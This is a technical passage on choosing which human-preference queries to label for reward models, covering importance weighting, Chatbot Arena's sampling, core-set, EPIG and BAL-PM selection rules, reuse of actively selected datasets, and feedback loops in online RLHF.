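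*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of cases instead of single ones. It also applies the approach to training, by minimising a loss that is a U-statistic. On real datasets, the estimates were more efficient than the baselines, and the confidence intervals contained the true value as often as intended.

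### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-known case of weighting in preference data. Chiang and colleagues designed an active rule that picks a pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for that pair:

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ so far, and $\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}$ is the estimated variance of its weighted votes. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be selected next as one with 1,000. When fitting the Bradley-Terry scores, the analysis divides each vote's loss by the probability of selecting its pair, so that every pair counts equally, as the stated target requires.

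A simulation based on 213,576 real votes compared the active rule with random sampling. To estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a given precision, random sampling needed 54% more votes than the active rule. To estimate the models' overall scores, which determine the ranking, random sampling needed only 5% more. The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which votes on one pair also inform the scores of all the other models, so choosing pairs carefully helped less with the scores.

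Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the platform did not appear to follow this active rule. They examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of matches, ten times the highest rate for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers recommended that the platform return to the rule. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the platform, but the platform's later changes suggest that the concern about sampling had some basis.

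Weights can correct unequal sampling rates if the sampling probabilities are known, although scores for models with few votes will still be less certain. They can't correct the other problems that Singh and colleagues describe. The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. A retired model can't be compared directly with a newer one, and no weight can supply the missing comparison. The ranking then depends on the Bradley-Terry model to link the retired and newer models through shared opponents.

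Some companies also tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Weighting the votes doesn't remove this error, because the error comes from choosing which score to publish.

The platform, now called Arena, has since changed its policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, describes sampling as typically uniform across public models, with higher rates for new and leading ones. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model before release, the model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's *Arena Rank*, an undated post on the ranking code, lists reweighting for models with fewer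 matches as a recent upgrade, which suggests that the site had not always applied the weights in the 2024 design.

Arena's policy states that scores remain unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set", but this can't hold for pairs with a probability of zero. The weights also adjust only for how often each pair of models appears, not for who visits the site or what they ask. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on October 26, 2026, the image leaderboard began counting votes from sessions in which models work as agents. If people ask for different images in those sessions, the scores now describe a different mix of prompts, even if every pair of models is weighted correctly.

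## Selection rules that keep the data representative

Importance weights can't supply answers to queries that a rule never picks, and large weights make estimates noisy. A developer can reduce both problems by choosing queries more evenly. A labelled set can be representative in the sense that it matches the pool's proportions, or in the sense that it includes something from every part of the pool. These goals conflict when most of the pool is one kind of prompt.

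### Density weighting

A classifier is least certain about cases near its decision boundary, and some of those are isolated oddities whose labels reveal little about any other case. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, point out that rules based on disagreement between models have the same weakness. Their remedy multiplies a query's usual score by its average similarity to the pool:

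$$A(q)=\phi(q)\times\Big(\frac1N\sum_{u}\mathrm{sim}(q,u)\Big)^{\beta}$$

Here $\phi$ is any measure of informativeness, such as entropy, and $\beta$ controls how much typicality counts. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two queries' numerical representations, or embeddings.

The number of similarities grows with the square of the pool size, so 93,000 queries need about 4.3 billion. The software can compute them once, before labelling starts. A more serious drawback is that the density factor ignores which queries already have labels, so the rule keeps selecting from a dense cluster if the model stays uncertain about it. That may be acceptable when labels are very scarce. *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025), on text classification, argues that favouring dense clusters helps most with small budgets.

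### Covering the pool with a core-set

A core-set is a small subset from which a model learns nearly as much as it would from the whole dataset. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose one without using uncertainty at all. Given the labelled set $L$ and a budget of $b$ new queries, their rule minimises the largest distance between any query in the pool and its nearest labelled neighbour:

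$$\min_{s:\,|s|\le b}\;\max_{u}\;\min_{j\in s\cup L}\Delta(u,j)$$

Finding the best set is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm approximates it. The algorithm picks the query farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, treats that query as labelled, and repeats until the batch is full. The largest distance from any remaining query to its nearest labelled neighbour is then at most twice the smallest possible.

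Sener and Savarese prove that this distance limits the gap between the model's average loss on the labelled set and on the whole pool. The proof assumes that similar inputs have similar label probabilities and that the trained model fits every label perfectly. People often disagree about which response is better, so a reward model could fit every label perfectly only by memorising noise.

In their image-recognition experiments, core-sets beat random sampling, while uncertainty-based rules did worse than random because they filled batches with similar images. An exact solver took about six minutes to choose 5,000 images from 50,000. The greedy step took two seconds but gave slightly lower accuracy.

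Core-set selection can do badly on text. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) reports scores of 56 to 59 for core-sets and 67 to 76 for random sampling on five tasks built from Yelp reviews. Outliers are a plausible cause, since the farthest query is often strange. Sener and Savarese anticipated outliers and let their exact solver leave one image in 10,000 uncovered, but that allowance may be too small for prompts typed by the public.

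### A fixed share of random queries

The simplest safeguard is to draw a query at random from the pool with probability $\varepsilon$ and use the active rule otherwise. If the pool matches the target $p$, and the active rule alone would produce the distribution $a$, the labelled queries follow

$$s(q)=\varepsilon\,p(q)+(1-\varepsilon)\,a(q)$$

When a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is drawn at random from the pool, no importance weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. A group that makes up a share $g$ of the pool will appear at least once among $n$ labels with probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon g)^n$. The urgent prompts in the earlier example make up 5% of the target, so with a random share of one fifth, about 300 labels give a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 59 under purely random sampling. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's predictions about urgent prompts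 or on how it represents them. Jayasinghe and colleagues' convergence proof relies on the same technique.

Mixing improves the plain average much less, because it only multiplies the bias by $1-\varepsilon$. In the example with ordinary and contested prompts, selecting one fifth at random lowers the contested share of the labels from 80% to 68%. The plain average falls from 50% to 47%, still well above the true error of 35%.

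Choosing some queries at random only slightly reduces the efficiency of active selection. If an actively chosen label is as useful as 1.5 random ones, active selection alone needs 33% fewer labels than random selection. With one random query in five, the average label is as useful as 1.4 random ones, and the reduction is 29%.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists sampling methods that range from pure random selection to Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model from the posterior and acts as if it were correct. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) divides queries between comparing strong responses with each other and finding pairs with uncertain outcomes. Both this method and Thompson sampling can still neglect a group on which every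 plausible model agrees.

### Scoring queries by what they reveal about the target

Expected information gain, the BALD rule, also rewards information about parameters that hardly affect the predictions anyone needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A model learns a smooth curve from measurements at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$, but the only predictions needed are for inputs between 0 and 1. As $M$ grows, the information the measurements provide about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information they provide about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

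Large pools make this worse because they contain more oddities. In a simulation, BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, and with 100,000 unlabelled points it did far worse than random sampling. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead score a query by its expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q^*\sim p}\Big[H[y^*\mid q^*,D]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[y^*\mid q^*,D,(q,y)]\Big]$$

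This is the expected drop in uncertainty about the answer $y^*$ to a random target query $q^*$ once someone has answered $q$. The formula includes the target distribution, as does Tang and colleagues' R-IDeA. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's 1992 work.

Nobody has to label the target queries, so a developer could use private conversations as targets while showing annotators only public prompts. A developer who has no target sample but knows the target's mix of classes can resample the pool to match that mix.

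In one experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG did much better than BALD, and it still did well when it had to draw its targets from that pool. EPIG needs more computation, since scoring a candidate in a classification task takes on the order of $MK$ steps with $M$ target queries and $K$ parameter settings, compared with $K$ for BALD. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the rule to pretrained tabular models that learn from examples in their input. The adapted rule adds each possible answer to the input and measures how the target predictions change, so the model needs no retraining.

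EPIG still relies on the model being uncertain where its predictions may be wrong. If every ensemble member predicts 0.90 for urgent prompts, those prompts score zero, even if the target sample contains many of them.

### The same pool under each rule

Suppose a pool has 100 prompts. Eighty form a dense cluster with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 19 form a sparse cluster with pairwise similarities of 0.6, and one is an outlier unlike the rest. Prompts in different clusters have a similarity of 0.1. All existing labels come from the dense cluster. For each group, the model assigns equal probability to two preference rates, and an answer about one group doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

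| Rule and score | Dense (0.70 or 0.30) | Sparse (0.80 or 0.20) | Outlier (0.90 or 0.10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 0.119 | 0.278 | 0.531 | Outlier |
| Density weighting, β = 1 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.005 | Dense |
| Density weighting, β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.053 | Sparse |
| Core-set, distance to nearest label | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.41 | Outlier |
| One fifth random, otherwise information gain | 16% chance | 4% chance | 80% chance | Usually the outlier |
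| EPIG, target same as pool | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.003 | Sparse |

Density weighting avoids the outlier, but its choice between the clusters depends on $\beta$, and the formula doesn't indicate the right value. The core-set rule selects the outlier first and then selects from the sparse cluster. An exact solver allowed to leave one prompt uncovered would select from the sparse cluster first.

EPIG accounts for both how much an answer would reveal and how often that knowledge will be useful. An answer about a sparse prompt reveals about five times as much about its own cluster as an answer about a dense prompt does, so EPIG chooses the sparse prompt even though the dense cluster is four times as large. If the real target were 90% dense and 10% sparse, EPIG would choose a dense prompt instead.

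### BAL-PM and redundant prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested these ideas on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Their data had 92,858 pairs of summaries but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so many pairs shared a post. BALD did not update its scores while filling a batch of 320, so it could select several pairs about the same post for one batch. Only about 70% of the posts in its batches were distinct, and its first batch included some posts more than ten times.

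Their own method, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), adds a term for the variety of the prompts:

$$\arg\max_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\; U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,H\big(X\cup\{x\}\big)$$

$U$ is the information gain for the pair of responses. $H$ estimates the entropy of the prompts $X$ chosen so far together with the candidate $x$, which is high when the prompts are widely spread in the language model's embedding space. For choosing the next prompt, $H$ reduces to

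$$\log D(x)-\frac1d\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not, and $n(x)$ counts the chosen prompts within that neighbourhood. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $d$ is a setting the researchers fixed at 1. Under their settings, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by another 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. The software updates these counts after every pick, which takes little computation because the ensemble doesn't change until the batch is complete. For most of the experiment, every prompt in a BAL-PM batch was distinct.

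Each method collected labels in 75 batches and trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same log-likelihood on held-out Reddit comparisons. BALD showed no benefit. BAL-PM needed 32% fewer labels with a base model of 70 billion parameters and 31% fewer with one of 140 billion.

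The saving was 68% on a test set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. All the training labels came from Reddit, so this figure measures how well the chosen Reddit labels carried over to news, where BALD also beat random sampling.

Removing either term made BAL-PM worse. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty hurt it considerably, which is consistent with the noise in preference labels, since annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

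The savings in labels do not count the validation set. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled comparisons in that set to tune the method and decide when to stop training, more than the roughly 24,000 labels that each rule collected. A developer with few labels could not tune as carefully. Melo and colleagues also measured only the preference model, not a policy trained on it.

BAL-PM selects prompts for variety rather than for how well they match the target. The term $\log D(x)$ favours prompts in sparse regions, the opposite of density weighting. In the pool of 100 prompts, BAL-PM would select the outlier first, because it has both the highest information gain and the most distant neighbours. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered across the embedding space.

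The BAL-PM paper calls its method stochastic, but the method always takes the top-scoring query, so it provides no selection probabilities for importance weights. The paper also compares BAL-PM with rules such as PowerBALD, which pick queries at random with probabilities that rise with the BALD score. BAL-PM did better on both test sets, but a developer who needs weights would have to add some randomly chosen queries.

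### Newer rules for preference data

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, get variety and informativeness from a single formula. Their rule, D-optimality, chooses the batch $\mathcal C$ that maximises

$$\Big|\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top\Big|$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in the reward model's last layer, and the bars denote a determinant. Suppose there are two features, length and tone, and the batch already has an evenly balanced pair that differs only in length. A second pair like it leaves the determinant at zero. A pair that differs only in tone raises it to 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, even if people prefer one side 90% of the time.

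D-optimality and a version of it that accounts for earlier labels performed best and gave the most stable results in tests of eight rules with three language models and two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the tests don't show how well the rules work when people disagree. Shen and colleagues preferred D-optimality to a related criterion partly because it doesn't require specifying which cases to predict, but this also means the formula doesn't account for the target cases. Liu and colleagues add that such designs often rely on local approximations of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are.

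*ActiveDPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to a policy trained directly on preferences. It gives a pair the score

$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

up to a constant, where the gradients show how each response's reward would change with the parameters and $V$ summarises the pairs already labelled. A pair scores highly if its gradient difference points in a direction that earlier pairs hardly covered.

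*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses queries for simulated robots in three steps. It favours movements that the current policy is likely to produce, ranks pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest ensemble predictions, then clusters the most uncertain pairs and takes the one nearest each centre. The method outperformed existing ones with the same number of queries. Its first step helps keep the data close to the target, which changes with the policy. But before the ranking, it discards every pair on which all ensemble members predict the same preference, so it would discard the urgent prompts on which they are all wrong. It also never selects movements with a below-average likelihood under the current policy.

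*ActiveUltraFeedback* avoids part of the problem by selecting within each prompt. Several language models answer every prompt, and the selection rule determines only which two answers to compare. This leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, although the chosen answers may still differ from the policy's own. Two of the paper's rules are designed to favour pairs with a clear difference in quality.

### Limits of the pool, the embedding and the annotators

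A selection rule can only pick queries that are in the pool. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) shows how much a pool can miss in a related problem, getting varied outputs from a model. On the Ambrosia dataset, the pools of sampled outputs contained at most 42% of the correct interpretations on average, and the selection methods recovered about half of those. Similarly, if a developer builds a preference pool from employees' prompts, a core-set will cover the employees' concerns thoroughly but may miss the public's. EPIG can use a separate target sample to choose among the available prompts, but it can't add the missing ones.

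Most of these rules also depend on the embedding. If an embedding puts "explain this contract" next to "explain this contract, I sign in five minutes", a core-set can include just one to represent both, and BAL-PM penalises choosing both. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* suggests checking whether an embedding separates pairs of texts that differ by one relevant edit. A developer could run this check before buying labels, but only for distinctions that someone has thought of. Shen and colleagues ask whether the embeddings that best capture human values differ fundamentally from those that suit text generation.

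Even if the selected prompts are perfectly representative, the annotators may not be. In the earlier example, half of the users prefer detail 80% of the time and the other half 20%, so the true average preference for detail is 50%. If nine in ten annotators belong to the first half, the labels will favor detail 74% of the time, whichever prompts the rule selects. Distances between prompts can't reveal this imbalance, so a developer has to record who answered each query and may need quotas for groups of annotators.

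## Reusing actively selected data to train other models

Labels are expensive and new models appear every few months, so a developer who replaces a reward model will usually want to train the next one on the same labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, call the later model a successor. The selection rule picked those labels to resolve the old model's uncertainties, and a successor may be uncertain about other things. Suppose the old reward model was poor at judging code, so the rule mostly selected code examples. A successor that already judges code well would learn little from those labels, and few of the remaining labels would cover any other subject.

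The model that selects the data sometimes differs by design from the model later trained on it. In *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, Tomanek and Morik (2011) point out that annotators can't wait for a large model to retrain after every answer, so a small, fast model may choose the queries instead. A team may also not know which model suits the problem until it has the data.

### The right comparison

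A chosen dataset is reusable by a successor if the successor does better with it, on average, than with an equal number of random queries:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{perf}(T_2(S_{\text{chosen}}))\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{perf}(T_2(S_{\text{random}}))\big]$$

Here $T_2$ is the successor's training procedure, and another model selected $S_{\text{chosen}}$. Comparing the successor with the old model would not test this, because a better model can outperform its predecessor even when trained on badly chosen data.

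Tomanek and Morik also compare the dataset with one that the successor would have selected for itself. Their score is

$$\mathrm{REU} = \frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{random}}} - 1$$

where each $A$ is the area under the successor's learning curve, which plots its performance against the number of labels. If the successor averages 70% accuracy with random data, 80% with its own selection and 77% with another model's, the score is 7/10 − 1 = −0.3. A score of zero means that the other model's selection was as good as its own, and a score below −1 means that it was worse than random data. The score is unstable when the successor's own selection barely beats random data, because the denominator is then close to zero.

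### How often reuse lost to random data

Lowell and colleagues tested reuse on four text classification datasets with a support vector machine and two neural networks (a CNN and an LSTM). All three models started from the same random 2.5% of the pool. Each then selected more texts using total uncertainty, disagreement within a committee or, for the neural networks, BALD. The researchers trained every model on every other model's selections and measured accuracy with 10% and 20% of the pool labeled, averaging each figure over ten runs. Their full results contain 128 comparisons between a reused dataset and random data.

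| Dataset | Reused data won | Tied | Random data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective statements | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| Movie reviews | 11 | 0 | 21 |
| Customer reviews | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| Types of question | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 48 (37.5%) | 5 | 75 |

When a model trained on its own selections, it did better than with random data 61% of the time. The 128 comparisons share models and datasets, so they are far from independent, and most of the gaps were under two points. But the large gaps all favoured random data. The biggest gain from reuse was 1.9 points, and the biggest loss was 8.9 points, for a CNN trained on customer reviews that a committee of LSTMs had selected.

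Reuse worked much better for finding names in text. Lowell and colleagues tried two models on two datasets, and the reused data did better than a random sample in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. One possible reason is that many sentences contain no names, so almost any model used to select informative sentences will improve on a random sample.

Tomanek and Morik found a similar difference between tasks. On five general classification datasets with four learning algorithms, reuse was worse than random sampling in 15 of 60 pairings, eight of them on a single dataset. For finding names, it was worse in only four of 40. In a few pairings, a model learned more from another model's selection than from its own.

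Later results with pretrained language models are also more encouraging. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, exchanged actively selected datasets between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models of similar design. They tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule and model pair. Over the whole learning curve, up to 1,500 labels, reuse beat random data in 40 combinations, did worse in 17 and made no significant difference in 15. For the part of the curve after the first 500 labels, the figures were 56, 5 and 11. A small reused dataset is therefore riskier than a large one, at least for these models.

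### Why reuse is hard to predict

It would be useful to know before labelling which successor models a dataset will suit. Tomanek and Morik tested whether reuse works better when the two models rank queries similarly, select similar data, or rely on similar features. None of these predicted reusability well. One obstacle is that similarity is symmetric but reusability isn't. On one dataset, a decision tree did better with data selected by a naive Bayes classifier than with data it selected itself (a score of 0.48), but the naive Bayes classifier did much worse with the tree's data than with randomly selected data (a score of −2.13).

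Jelenić and colleagues measured how much two models' selections differed at each step. Reuse tended to work less well when the selections differed more, but the correlations were weak, from −0.11 to −0.38. The selection rule affected these differences more than the choice of models did. BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with variety, beat random data in 20 of 24 cases over the whole learning curve, compared with 10 of 24 for a rule that used only uncertainty. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BADGE samples along the whole boundary between classes, which different models place in roughly the same position. A rule based only on uncertainty tends to take many similar examples from one part of the boundary at a time, and that part differs between models.

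Two datasets can also share almost no queries and be equally good. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) compared two ways of updating the same language model between batches. Once the methods diverged, their batches overlapped by less than 2%, but the final scores were no worse. A developer therefore can't reject an old dataset just because the new model would have picked other queries.

### Why importance weights don't guarantee reuse

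If every query had some chance of selection, importance weights correct the proportions of the selected dataset for any successor model. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* explains why this isn't enough, using an example where the cases lie along a line. Two large clusters are in the middle, and a tiny cluster at each end holds 1% of the cases. The labels alternate between yes and no from one cluster to the next. A linear model can draw only one boundary, so it does best by separating the large clusters and getting the tiny ones wrong. It therefore selects most of its queries near the middle. A more flexible successor could classify all four clusters correctly, but it needs labels from the ends.

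Suppose the linear model's rule picks cases from the ends half as often as random sampling would. Among 200 labels, a random sample has four from the ends on average and the chosen set has two. A weight of 2 gives those two labels the influence of four, but the successor still trains on only two cases from the ends. In the paper's experiment, the flexible successor did worse with weighted active data than with random data, especially when there were few labels. With enough labels, even the under-sampled ends are adequately covered, and active selection may then work better than random sampling.

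Large weights can also make the successor less accurate. In another simulation, a sparse ring of outliers surrounded two dense clusters, and each outlier had the opposite label from the nearest cluster. The selection rule occasionally picked an outlier and gave it a large weight, which distorted the successor's boundary. With 1,000 unlabelled cases to choose from, the successor's error was 3.7% with weighted active data and 2.3% with random data. This result required tuning the density of the ring, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. On four existing datasets, removing the weights helped some successors and hurt others.

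The paper also asks when reuse would be guaranteed on every possible problem. It argues for two necessary conditions:

- The selecting model must be able to represent every solution that the successor can.
- The successor must be able to represent the selecting model's best solution.

A developer who moves to a more capable reward model no longer meets the first condition. Reusing the data can still work, as it often did in the experiments, but the developer has to test whether it does.

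### Preference data across training algorithms

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested the reuse of actively selected preference data. The researchers used selection rules to choose between responses from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts, and an LLM judge supplied the labels. The model used for selection was built on a Qwen3 reward model. The researchers then used the data to train a separate reward model and to train policies with DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO.

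The table gives the improvement over the untrained base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward-model column uses RewardBench 2, and the other columns average four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

| Rule | Pairs it favours | Reward model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst | 0.312 | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
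| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DTS | Two likely bests | 0.224 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two reliably good responses | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DeltaQwen | A small and a large Qwen3 model | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the paper's own rules, matched or beat random selection in every column, but their large advantage under DPO mostly disappeared under IPO and SimPO. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO, so DeltaUCB's leads of 0.003 and 0.009 could be chance. DRTS's lead is more convincing under IPO, but only about one standard deviation under SimPO.

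Data selected by the other rules did not transfer reliably. InfoMax, the closest of them to classical active learning, produced a dataset that was good for training the reward model but terrible for training policies. After IPO training on its pairs, the policy's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 76% to almost zero. InfoMax often selected responses from small, older models because their erratic quality made the outcome hard to predict. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but the two in each pair were too similar in quality to teach the policy much. On the judge's five-point scale, MaxMinLCB's preferred and rejected responses averaged 4.86 and 4.68, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for DRTS. DeltaQwen, a fixed rule that needs no labels, had the highest score under DPO but did worse than random selection everywhere else.

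These results are weaker evidence about successors built on newer language models. The selecting model and the successors came from different families, but every successor started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, so the researchers varied the training algorithm and not the base model. The rules also left the mix of prompts unchanged, and a rule that dropped whole kinds of prompt might harm a successor more.

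The researchers also tuned each active rule's settings separately for DPO and for reward modelling, so the figures in those two columns may come from different datasets. A developer who collects labels once has to use one dataset for both.

### What to record for later users

To test whether the data can be reused, a later developer needs some randomly chosen queries for comparison. Lowell and colleagues note that this random sample must be fairly large, and that having to collect it separately defeats the purpose of active learning. Drawing a fixed share of the queries at random during the original collection provides the sample at little extra cost, as long as the software records which queries were random.

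Even then, the test is rough. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them random. A developer could train the successor separately on 1,000 random labels and 1,000 actively selected ones, then test both versions on the other 1,000 random labels. If accuracy is about 70%, each measurement has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the test would miss most gaps as small as those in Lowell and colleagues' experiments. They also warn that an advantage early in selection may not last, so the result might not hold for all 10,000 labels.

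With the selection probabilities, a later user can reweight the data towards a new target. The software has to save them during selection, because they depend on the selecting model's state at each step and can't be recomputed once that model is gone. Estimating them afterwards from the density of the data gives unreliable weights, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* points out. If the rule always took the top-scoring query, the record should include that fact, because weights can't correct for it. Keeping the unlabelled part of the pool also helps, since a later developer can see which queries the rule passed over and buy labels for them.

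The record should also identify the model that selected the data and the exact selection rule, including its settings. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends putting the rule under version control and rechecking the dataset's coverage whenever the rule changes.

A model that selects training data may also pass on its own preferences. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to have a particular preference and had them select training images for other models. The preference carried over to models that started from the same base checkpoint, but the four combinations with different checkpoints did not meet the paper's criterion for transfer. The paper tested only deliberately trained preferences, not biases that arise naturally. Still, a developer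 who knows which base checkpoint the selecting model started from can check a successor from the same checkpoint for the selecting model's known biases.

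## Feedback loops in repeated preference collection

In online preference learning, people keep labelling during training and each model helps create the data for the next one, so the same gap in the data can recur in every round. A developer who reuses an old dataset inherits its gaps only once. In each online round, the current policy generates candidate responses, and a selection rule, usually based on the current reward model, picks the pairs that people will judge. The developer uses these judgments to update the reward model and the policy, and the updated policy generates the next candidates. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a simpler loop that has no selection rule and relies on the policy's randomness for variety.

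An early error persists in this loop if nobody provides the labels that would correct it. This can happen because the policy stops generating a kind of response, the selection rule stops selecting such responses for labeling, or the system assigns the label itself.

### Responses the policy stops writing

The policy that maximises the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, is

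$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

With a small $\tau$, a modest error in the reward can almost eliminate a type of response. Suppose the reference model writes brief and detailed answers equally often, and noise in the first labels makes brief answers look one point worse than detailed ones. At $\tau = 0.1$, the new policy writes one brief answer for every $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ detailed ones. With 1,000 pairs in each later round, a brief answer appears about once in eleven rounds. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so brief answers still become rarer, but by less.

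A good response can also be rare from the start. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO may then take a very long time to find it. They consider a case with only two possible responses and one labelled pair per round. For any $\tau$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which every policy stays at least 1/8 of a point below the best achievable objective, with some fixed probability, for

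$$T = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds. At $\tau = 0.05$ that is only six rounds, but at $\tau = 0.01$ it is about 134,000. This is a worst case, with a reference model chosen to cause trouble.

Their remedy has people compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, and adds a term to the training loss that pushes the policy away from what the reference model usually writes. In a preliminary test, the method matched other versions of DPO while using much less preference data. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses the comparisons collected so far to calculate a bonus that steers the policy towards kinds of response that those comparisons hardly covered.

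### Questions the selection rule stops asking

If each new model is wrongly confident in the same places as the last one, a cluster missed in one round will be missed in every later round. Runaway feedback can also occur without false confidence, because the system finds more of whatever it searches for most.

The clearest formal model comes from policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer chooses a district with probability proportional to the number of crimes on record there, and any crime the officer finds goes on the record. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the records so far and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit, the next new record comes from district A with probability

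$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

When districts A and B have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to A is random. Starting from one record in each district, that share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. When the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%. If the districts have equal records, B supplies 52% of the new ones. Its additional records attract more visits, which produce still more records.

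Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues used Oakland data for two districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should receive 56.7% of visits if visits are proportional to crime. When the data included only crimes the officer discovered, the first district ended up with all the visits. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, their formula gives that district 59.9% of visits, which is still 3.2 percentage points too high.

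The remedy is to keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the system keeps 10% of the discoveries from A and 90% of those from B. The ratio of new records from the two districts then matches the ratio of their true rates. Ensign and colleagues note that importance weights would make the same correction without discarding any records.

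A team looking for a reward model's weak spots could build the same loop by accident. If it divides its queries between medical and legal prompts according to how many errors it has found in each, and the error rate is slightly higher on legal prompts, almost all its queries will eventually go to legal prompts. Dividing the errors by the number of queries on each topic would avoid this, as long as both topics keep getting some queries. A Bradley-Terry fit already works with rates, because it models which response people choose given the pair they saw. Fine-tuning a policy on winning responses still depends on how many responses of each kind were shown. If 90% of the policy's responses are detailed and people have no preference, 90% of the winners will be detailed too, and fine-tuning on them should leave that share unchanged.

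### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

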